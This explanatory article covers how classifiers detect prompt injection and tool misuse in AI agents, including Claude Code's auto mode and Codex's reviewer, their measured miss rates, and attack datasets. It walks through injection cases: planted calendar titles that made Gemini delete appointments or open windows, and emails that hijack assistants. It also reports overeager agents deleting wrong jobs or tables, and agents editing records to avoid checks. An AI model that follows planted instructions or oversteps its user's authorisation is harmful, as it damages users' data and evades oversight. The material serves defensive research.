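# Training and testing classifiers that detect attacks on AI agents

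## What a security classifier for an AI agent has to detect

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools, for example to search a mailbox, open a web page, run a command or send a message. Much of the text these tools return comes from people the user doesn't know. An attacker can try to hijack the agent by putting instructions in an email or web page that the agent might load. A security classifier is a separate model that classifies such text, or the action the agent is about to take, as an attack or harmless.

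### How a stranger's text gets in

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to run a tool with particular arguments (a tool call). If it produces a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result (the tool output) to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final answer.

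For example, a user asks an assistant that reads their email and calendar what is on for Thursday. The model calls the calendar tool, and the program appends three events to the prompt. Two come from colleagues. The third is an invitation from a stranger, and its description contains a plausible agenda followed by an instruction to find recent invoices in the mailbox and forward them to an outside address. The prompt now contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's instruction. The model may summarize Thursday's events, or it may follow the stranger's instruction and call the email tool.

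*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, which the researchers tested on their own accounts. They put instructions into the titles of calendar invitations and then asked the assistant about upcoming events. Across 14 attack scenarios, the assistants' actions included deleting appointments, switching on a boiler and streaming the user's video through Zoom. In one scenario, the assistant opened the windows of an apartment, but only after the user had typed a word such as "thanks", so the latest message alone would not have revealed the cause. Google responded with several layers of defence, including classifiers, before the researchers published.

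### Why the model cannot go by position

A language model may follow commands that turn up inside a calendar entry. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates data from instructions. Databases once had a comparable weakness, and engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting what a visitor typed as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix.

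*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) expresses the problem in notation. The developer writes a prompt *p*, the program appends outside data *d*, and the model *F* computes *F*(*p*‖*d*), where ‖ joins two strings, so whoever writes *d* writes part of the model's input.

Model makers label each stretch of the prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to give some roles more weight than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small probes to identify these roles from the model's internal activations. They used identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so the probes could learn only the label's effect. When a text's style conflicted with its label, the probes mostly indicated the role that the style suggested. Across 1,000 attempts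 to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from about 2% where the probes showed the least role confusion to 70% where they showed the most.

A second experiment suggests that this correlation is causal. The researchers planted fake "reasoning" that imitated the model's own, then had another model rephrase it to remove that style but keep the argument. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Most of the current models in the same study did ignore an ordinary planted command almost every time. Ye and colleagues suspect that such models have memorised familiar attacks rather than learned to keep track of who is speaking, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

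### Prompt injection, tool misuse and jailbreaks

The stranger's sentence in the calendar is a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in content the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this "agent hijacking". Many authors call it "indirect prompt injection" to stress that the attacker never addresses the agent directly.

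In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to persuade the model to ignore its maker's restrictions, for instance to obtain instructions for a weapon. People confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection often enough that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post complaining about it. They can't be told apart by wording alone, since the fake reasoning in the role-confusion study worked in both chat messages and web pages. They differ in who wrote the text and who is harmed. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on this basis, listing jailbreaks under attacks by the system's primary user and indirect injection under attacks by third parties.

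Tool misuse is a tool call that harms the user or goes beyond what the user authorised, whatever caused it. Injection is one possible cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), about the company's programming agent, lists three more: an overeager agent, an honest mistake, and a model pursuing a goal of its own, though the company said it was not seeing this last cause in practice at the time. In one case, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. Similarly, a user might ask the calendar assistant to clear Friday afternoon, and it might cancel a meeting that a dozen other people were due to attend. Neither case involves text planted by an attacker, so a classifier that looks only for such text would miss both.

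A classifier for agents has to detect prompt injection and tool misuse. A company that opens its agent to the public may well need to detect jailbreaks too, but that is a separate task. The suspicious text in a jailbreak is in the user's own request, which the agent should normally obey, rather than in a tool output, which the agent should use only as information.

Ordinary mail is full of instructions meant for the human reader, and a classifier should not flag them. A colleague's invitation may ask everyone to read the budget and reply by Wednesday, for example. Jacob and colleagues also do not count content as an attack if it merely misinforms, such as an event with the wrong room, because the agent is still doing the user's task, only with bad data. However, a user who asks the agent to go through the inbox and do whatever the messages require gives some authority to everyone who has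 sent one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's browser agent, advises users against such broad requests. The same sentence can therefore be an attack under one request and legitimate under another, and not every classifier is given the request.

### What the attacker wants

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, divides attacks by goal, following BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and code. In the calendar example they would look like this:

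- **A harmful action.** The assistant forwards the invoices. OpenAI's own demonstration was nastier: a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.
- **An unrelated task.** The assistant breaks off to translate a paragraph or solve a puzzle that the stranger supplied.
- **A changed answer to the user's own task.** The summary of Thursday comes back scrambled, or leaves out a meeting.

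Harmful actions understandably get most of the attention. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test bed of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and every attacker goal in it is an action. It leaves the other two goals untested, and attacks with those goals are hard to detect. Liu ran a range of classifiers on BIPIA, each set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless items. PIGuard, which had trained on BIPIA material, caught 93% of the injections that asked for an unrelated task. The next best caught 39%, and none of the rest caught more than 20%.

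An attack that changes an assistant's answer is more worrying than one that makes it waste a minute on a puzzle, because changing the answer need not involve any harmful tool call. If an attack makes the assistant leave a meeting out of its summary, a check on the assistant's actions would show only a routine calendar lookup. Only a check on the incoming text or the answer itself could detect the attack.

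### What the attacker controls, knows and can observe

A detection figure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. In Liu's threat model, which suits most assistants, the attacker controls part of what some tool returns (an event description, an email body, a product review) but cannot alter the user's request, the agent or the classifier. Nassi and colleagues needed the victim's email address, a laptop and less than a day of preparation to gain that control. Accepting calendar invitations only from known senders would block some of these attempts, but not those from someone the victim knows, such as a colleague or a former friend.

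Attackers vary in how much they know about the system. NIST calls them white-box if they know the whole system, including the model's weights, black-box if they know almost nothing, and gray-box if they fall in between. Background knowledge may not help attackers much, since Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that details about the system or the victim only marginally improved the attacks of the time.

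Feedback probably matters more. A stranger who sends one invitation learns only whether the invoices arrive, but they can also open an account with the same assistant and test attacks there in private. If anyone can download the classifier, the stranger can run it at home and see the exact score of every draft. It is safest to assume that a determined attacker will do both. CAISI saw attack success rise dramatically once testers wrote attacks for the particular model they were testing.

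### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that do.

The table applies both to PIGuard, on tool outputs from AgentDojo. The counts follow from the rates and totals that Liu published.

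| Threshold | Tool outputs | Alarm | No alarm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | 432 with an injection | 316 | 116 | Detection rate 73.1% |
| Default (0.5) | 585 harmless | 117 | 468 | False-positive rate 20.0% |
| Raised | 432 with an injection | 9 | 423 | Detection rate 2.1% |
| Raised | 585 harmless | about 6 | about 579 | False-positive rate 1% |

All four rows show the same classifier at different thresholds. At the default threshold, it catches nearly three quarters of the injections but also stops a fifth of the harmless outputs. Raising the threshold eliminates almost all the false alarms, but also almost all the detections. A detection rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the corresponding false-positive rate.

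The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, which differs from the share of alarms that are false. At the default threshold, 117 of the 433 alarms (27%) are false, and that percentage would change with the mix of attacks and harmless items even if the classifier stayed the same. Some developers report the miss rate instead of the detection rate. Anthropic, for example, reports a false-negative rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions, which is a detection rate of 83%.

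The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves the goal. Neither of the two rates above measures this, because the agent may ignore an injection that the classifier misses. Debenedetti and colleagues compute the attack success rate over pairs of one user task and one attacker goal. In a stricter version, they try several attacks on each pair and count the attacker as successful if any of them works.

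An attack success rate can change a great deal depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation, commissioned by the company, of 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Against one rival product, 42 of the 720 attempts succeeded (5.83%). If a scenario counts as lost when any of its ten attempts succeeds, those 42 successes could mean anywhere from 5 lost scenarios (7%) to 42 (58%), depending on how they are spread across scenarios. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with its unit and number of attempts.

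### The other two families of defence

Besides classifiers, there are two other ways to defend an agent against attacks. The first is to train the agent itself to resist them. OpenAI does this for its browser agent by having a language model try injections against a simulated copy of the agent, then training the agent on the attacks that work. The company still considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved. The second is to design the system so that untrusted text can influence only certain things. In a scheme by Jacob and colleagues, one model reads the untrusted text but cannot choose actions. Another model chooses the actions but receives only numbers, yes-or-no values and selections from a fixed list. In a calendar assistant, for example, the second model could learn that an event starts at three and lasts an hour without seeing the text itself. Attack success fell to zero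 in their three case studies, one of which was a calendar scheduler. The scheme is less flexible, however, because some tasks depend on the actual words of an email.

A classifier is by far the easiest of the three defenses to add, because it screens what passes in and out of a finished agent without changing the agent or its model. Retraining the model to resist attacks requires access to it, and many teams only rent theirs. A restrictive design means rebuilding the application. Jacob and colleagues object that neither a classifier nor retraining guarantees protection against an attacker who adapts.

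## Choosing what the classifier reads and when it acts

A classifier can read an agent's data at three points. It can read each tool output before the program adds it to the prompt, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the prompt (its activations), or each tool call that the agent proposes before the program runs it. In the calendar example, a classifier on tool outputs would read the stranger's event description, one on activations would read the model's activations as it processes that description, and one on tool calls would read the proposed email with the invoices attached. A classifier's position limits which attacks it can catch, however good its training.

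### Screening tool outputs

A classifier that screens tool outputs acts earliest, before the planted text enters the prompt. It can therefore catch attacks that only change the agent's answer as well as those that cause a harmful action.

The screen can't catch misuse that no planted text caused. When the programming agent picked the wrong job to cancel, it had read an accurate list of jobs, which the screen would have been wrong to flag. The model made the error after that, when it chose from the list. More training data can't fix this, because the text that the screen reads contains no evidence of the error.

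Screening takes longer the more the agent reads, since the classifier has to process every file, web page and command output. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on the same set of tasks. The average time per task rose from 54 seconds with no defence to 101 seconds with a filter from ProtectAI and 118 seconds with PIGuard. Some of the extra time probably came from agents retrying after a filter had removed text they needed.

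### Checking proposed actions

A check on actions compares a proposed tool call with what the user asked for. The cause of a bad call doesn't matter, so the same check can stop an agent that is hijacked, overeager or mistaken. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to post the project's secret keys to a web address "for validation". The check can block this call without reading the file, because the user never asked the agent to send secrets to an outside address.

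This check can miss attacks that only change the agent's answer, and it can also miss harmful side effects of a call that looks right. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases of the second kind, in which Claude Code's action check allowed exactly the command that the user had requested. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program, which also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and giving the approver a short report of the effects. In the database case, the report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was reason enough to block the command.

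With those reports, the approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision and cost about two cents per task. The sandbox added about half a second to each command the approver allowed. Three-second checks can slow an agent considerably if it takes hundreds of steps, so products tend to check only the actions that could do real damage. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval only for actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review.

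### Reading activations

A language model represents each token of its prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. A small classifier, or probe, can be trained on labelled examples to read these activations. In Ye and colleagues' study of role confusion, probe readings correlated with how often attacks succeeded. An activation classifier might therefore detect that an injection is working before the agent acts. However, this correlation doesn't establish what share of attacks a classifier would detect at a known false-positive rate.

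Reading activations adds little computation, because the agent's model produces them anyway. Getting access to them is harder, because a team that rents its model usually gets back only text. A team that has the weights should expect to retrain the classifier when it changes the model. This kind of classifier would probably also miss honest mistakes, because a model that mistakes a colleague's job for the user's may well have much the same activations as one that has picked the right job.

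### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In auto mode, Claude Code runs without asking the user to approve each command. Auto mode screens tool outputs and checks actions.

The screen runs on Anthropic's servers and scans files, web pages, command output and replies from outside tools. If it flags the text, the program adds the text to the prompt with a warning that the agent should treat the content as suspect and go back to what the user asked for.

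Fixed rules decide which actions reach the action check. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, skip it. Edits to most files inside the project folder also skip it, because the user can review them with version control. Shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and most other actions go to the classifier. Users can write rules that allow particular commands without a check, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code to run, such as permission to run anything in Python.

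The action check has two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking reads the conversation and outputs a single token, yes or no. If the answer is to block, the same model reads the prompt again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Because only the final instruction changes, the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

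This action check is a general model with a classification prompt. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design. By November 2026 the default was Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, although Anthropic's servers now review many actions without a separate request to that model. The prompt explains how to work out what a command really does and what counts as the user's consent. Customers can edit the parts that tell the classifier what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. They can also change a setting to run the check on a different model, which suggests that it doesn't depend on special training.

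Less is public about the screen. Anthropic calls it a "probe", a word researchers often use for a small classifier that reads activations. In its posts on auto mode, the company has not explained what the probe reads or how it was trained, and has not given a separate detection rate for it. The published figures for the action check therefore measure the performance of a prompted general model, and are little help in predicting how well a specially trained classifier would do in the same place.

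### Why the action check gets no tool outputs

The action check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent can give a persuasive excuse for a bad action, such as that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes tool outputs because injections arrive in them, and the classifier is itself a language model that an injection could manipulate. An attacker therefore has to get past the screen and then make the agent propose a call that looks acceptable to a classifier that hasn't read the injected text.

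When Anthropic put the agent's prose and the tool outputs back into the input, the classifier did worse on the company's set of overeager actions, possibly because a shorter transcript is easier to read. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't trace a detail to its source. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier's input doesn't show who owns that job, or whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

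OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex. According to *Auto-review*, its reviewer, also a general model with a prompt, reads the relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and can look up more information. Only the agent's hidden reasoning is withheld. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. The figure fell to 90.2% when they included deletions and data tampering, though they considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, but they don't report whether the testers did so through tool outputs.

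A compromise is for the program to fetch particular facts for the classifier while still withholding the raw outputs. Claude Code now runs a status check itself before a command that could destroy unsaved work, and gives the classifier the result. It also looks up whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

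Auto mode relies heavily on the user's messages as evidence of consent. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege various defences leave open, reports that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction to make it was in the user's message. This is roughly how auto mode is meant to work. Presumably, though, if a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, auto mode may treat instructions in the email as the user's own. A similar problem arises when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, because the first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's message and everything looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the second agent starts and reviews that agent's work at the end.

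### Anthropic's own evaluations

Anthropic tested the action check on three sets of tool calls:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic staff | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets some additional dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is closest to ordinary use, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Those actions came from sessions where an employee refused them or someone flagged them later. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier might miss more of those.

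In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative, which for most users is clicking "approve" themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed.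 Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The gap is large enough that it is probably real, but the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas in the real misses the hard part was usually judging whether the user had consented. The study also doesn't report a false-positive rate for auto mode.

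Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. None of the 720 attempts in the commissioned test succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards, so the classifiers had almost nothing to prevent. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model. Willison asked for more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem.

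### The stress test that found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published miss rate for auto mode, 81.0%. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files, and varied how clearly each one named its target. For each request, an answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change. Of the 253 changes the agent attempted, 142 went beyond the answer key, and auto mode allowed 115 of those.

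Fifty-one of the 115 misses never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project folder, which skip the action check. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files there, so an agent that couldn't find the proper command edited the records instead. Among the changes that reached the classifier, it missed 64 of 91 unpermitted ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (31.9%).

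Ji and colleagues say that these results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 actions happened in real work, and someone had recognised each one as a problem. The stress test uses invented, deliberately vague requests, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side under similar names. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it lacked context about the environment.

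Another problem is that the answer key is stricter than some of the requests. Some requests mention "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without the word "my", yet the key permits changes only to the user's own jobs. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests through the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Of the 143 actions that broke the answer key, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output, so the classifiers had not been given the limits they failed to enforce.

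That only partly excuses them, because under auto mode's prompt, whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised. By Anthropic's standard, a vague request should therefore often have led to a block. The three products also blocked permitted and forbidden actions at rates that did not differ significantly.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and project the agent could touch, and submitted the same recorded actions again:

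| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures are based on only 24 forbidden actions, and repeated runs on the original requests gave 13, 10 and 16 misses, but the improvement is much larger than that variation. The added sentences came from the answer key, and a real user's instructions would be less complete. Codex also approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

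The same study tested whether an action check should read tool outputs. Across nine models with a common prompt, adding tool outputs to the original requests didn't help, and the miss rate went from 58% to 62%. When the requests stated the user's limits, adding tool outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The miss rate fell most, from 60% to 4%, when the agent cancelled jobs by number, because only an earlier tool output showed who owned the job. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool outputs therefore has a real downside when the user has set clear limits. But none of these outputs contained an injection, so the study measured the benefit of reading them but not the risk. Developers can get some of the benefit by using a Claude Code feature to attach a note to a tool's result, for instance naming the job's owner, which the classifier then reads.

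Clear limits helped the agents even more than they helped the classifiers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated in the request, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

### What happens after an alarm

Dropping a suspicious tool output is the simplest response, but it can remove information the agent needs. Wang and colleagues tested this on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in which some tool outputs also contain legitimate instructions the agent has to follow. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 51% of the time and agents completed 35% of the users' tasks. PIGuard reduced attack success to 1.4%, but agents then completed only 3% of the tasks. With ProtectAI's filter, they completed less than 1%. Dropping text also lets an attacker disrupt the agent's work without hijacking it, since one planted comment could make the filter drop a whole web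 page.

Cutting out only the malicious part preserves more, provided that the system can find it. ActGuard, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, starts from the agent's action and works backwards. At each step the agent also predicts one to three tools it might use next. If it then calls a tool outside that list, ActGuard looks for the text responsible. It divides earlier tool outputs into short chunks, selects the five most relevant to the call, and gives each chunk *s* a score:

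Δ(*s*) = [log P(*f* | *H*) − log P(*f* | *H* without *s*)] − [log P(*g* | *H*) − log P(*g* | *H* without *s*)]

Here *f* is the tool the agent called, *g* is the most likely tool on the predicted list, and *H* is the user's request plus everything that has happened so far. P is the probability a small language model assigns to a tool's name, and ActGuard divides each logarithm by the name's length in tokens. A positive score means the chunk made the unexpected tool more likely relative to the expected one.

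An attacker might change only an address or an amount, not which tool the agent calls, so ActGuard also searches the earlier outputs for the source of the call's arguments. Without that search, attack success on one part of the benchmark rose from 3% to 24.5%. A second model then reads the suspect chunks together with their neighbours. If it confirms an injection, ActGuard masks those chunks and the agent chooses its action again. On the full benchmark, ActGuard reduced attack success to 2.1%, and agents completed 47.5% of the tasks, more than with no defence. The average task took 106 seconds instead of 54. ActGuard looks only for injected text, so it would miss an agent's own mistakes.

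Auto mode responds to a suspicious tool output by warning the agent and leaving all the text in place. A false alarm therefore does very little harm, but a real injection also reaches the agent, and the defence depends on the agent heeding the warning. Anthropic's posts give no figure for how often it does.

When an action looks suspicious, Claude Code and Codex block the call and send the agent the reason, along with an instruction to look for a safer route instead of a way around the block. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials. In the database case from *Shall We Approve?*, the agent made a backup after the block and ran only the update. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try once more instead of ending the session.

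Each new attempt also gives a hijacked agent another chance to get through, so both products limit the number of denials. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer still examines it and may refuse again. Anthropic includes data leaks among the actions its classifier should never approve, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

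Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier fails to give a verdict. This default is safer, but it can make a broken classifier look good. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but Opus had refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests. False alarms rose from 23 to 134 of 224 permitted actions.

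Asking a person is the traditional last resort, but the study of 1,053 testers suggests that it works badly as a routine. It also requires someone to be there. When Claude Code runs unattended and reaches the limit on blocks, Anthropic now has it skip the action and continue working. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work.

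## Collecting the training data, including recorded failures

To train a classifier, a team needs examples labelled as attack or harmless. A classifier that screens tool outputs needs ordinary outputs, realistic outputs that contain attacks, and hard negatives, which are harmless outputs that closely resemble attacks. A classifier that checks actions needs harmful and harmless tool calls.

### The four kinds of example

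In the calendar example, the attack sample is the whole tool output, which contains three events, with the stranger's instruction in the last event's description. The instruction alone would be a poor sample, because the form of the training inputs largely determines which inputs a classifier works on.

Ordinary outputs should come from the same sources as the attacked ones. If the attacks are in forum pages and the harmless pages come from news sites, a classifier can do well in training just by telling forums from news. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a web-page dataset from the AI company Perplexity, avoids this by pairing each page that contains an injection with a copy that is identical except that the injection is missing.

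Hard negatives are harmless content that resembles an attack, such as a security newsletter that quotes one or a colleague's email asking someone to forward a report. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a dataset of simulated agent runs, includes 1,500 runs with such content. In one, an oil company employee asks for a summary of an email thread. The thread contains a request to forward a document to the company's own audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. Among the hard negatives, 97% contained at least one of 26 suspicious terms, such as "audit" and "transfer", compared with 71% of the runs in which an attack succeeded. A classifier that relied on these terms would flag a larger share of the hard negatives than of the successful attacks.

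Each tool call has to be stored with the user's request, because the label depends on both. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) match every harmful run with a generated harmless run that uses the same tools. Without the harmless runs, a classifier could learn to treat any use of an email tool as a warning sign.

Training sets usually contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. *StepShield* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent runs, has equal numbers of runs with and without misbehavior for training. In its main test set, which is meant to resemble real use, the agent misbehaves in 639 of 7,935 runs (8%). That share is probably still much higher than most assistants would encounter.

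### Where to get attacks

Published benchmarks are the easiest source of training data, but Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMail-Inject* that most contain only 100 to 1,000 attacks built from a few templates. A simple text classifier is enough to reduce attack success on AgentDojo to 8%. A team that trains on a benchmark also can no longer use it as a fair test.

Contests produce more varied attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a contest against a simulated email assistant in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails, of which 208,095 were unique. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past the defences, and make the assistant send a particular message. The dataset records which stages each email passed. About 29,000 unique emails triggered the sending tool, and about 3,000 of those also went undetected.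 The contestants knew which defences they faced and got feedback on each attempt, as a determined attacker might.

The main weakness of this dataset is that nearly all the attacks have the same goal. In three of the four levels in the main phase, the goal was to get a message reading "confirmation" sent to one fixed address, and in the fourth it was to leak a profit forecast. A classifier could learn the address, so a team should replace it with many others before training. The contest also used two older models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, but 47% of the attacks succeeded when the researchers replayed them against the newer GPT-5 mini.

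The security company Gray Swan ran a broader contest with AI companies and government institutes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios comprise 18 with general tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed it. In one scenario, a planted email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This example is valuable for an email classifier because the assistant routinely marks messages as read.

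Outsiders can't train on most of this data. Gray Swan published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked against Alibaba's Qwen model and none of which had worked against any closed model. On request, it runs evaluations on a larger set of 2,679 attacks. AI companies receive the attacks on their own models and on open ones, and the British and American government institutes receive everything. An earlier Gray Swan contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also included attacks by the assistant's own users, for instance to see another patient's medical records. A team with access to such data would have to separate these jailbreaks from the injections.

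Production traffic contains injections that real attackers planted. The original BrowseSafe had 14,719 pages, and BrowseSafe++ has 38,675 pairs. Perplexity's browser agent read the injections in 32,187 of these pairs on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues started from 1.15 million candidate pages, removed duplicates, and had three models judge twice whether each remaining page contained an injection. They kept the 58,036 pages (5.3%) that received at least four yes votes out of six.

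The candidates were pages that Perplexity's existing classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns. The dataset therefore lacks attacks that both methods missed, which would be the most useful for training. About 96% of the collected attacks are blunt, explicit commands, and when the researchers replayed a sample unchanged against seven agents, the attacks succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. Only 1,355 of the pairs (3.5%) come from email sites, so someone building an email classifier would need to find most of their data elsewhere.

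Automated generators can supply attacks for any setting. Gray Swan's generator, Shade, learned from attacks in Gray Swan's contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Shade inserted injections into 85 recorded agent runs. Each injection had to go where a stranger could realistically put text, and that place had to accept text of any length. The first condition also makes sense for training data, because an attack in a field that only the user can edit teaches the classifier to look for attacks where strangers can't put them.

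Many generated attacks fail, so a team needs to run them against an agent to find out which work. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model sort successful contest attacks into 12 families of technique and write 500 new attacks from them. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

### Public traces with labelled steps

A check on actions requires traces, which are full records of agent runs. Several 2026 datasets label each step of a trace. For example, *ToolSafe* (2026) introduces TS-Bench, which adds step labels to runs based on four older datasets, including AgentDojo.

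| Source | Size | Labels | Origin of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinjari and Saint-Germain | 12,536 traces, 71,024 steps | Each step harmless, injection followed, hijacked, or injection resisted | Injection |
| *StepShield* | 9,429 traces | The step where misbehaviour begins | The agent itself |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10,815 records | Each action safe or unsafe, with an explanation | Injection in 63% of records |
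| *ToolSafe* | Runs based on four older datasets | Each tool call safe, controversial or unsafe | Injection or a harmful request |

As of September 2026, Zheng and colleagues had released their classifier but not this data, according to Pinjari and Saint-Germain.

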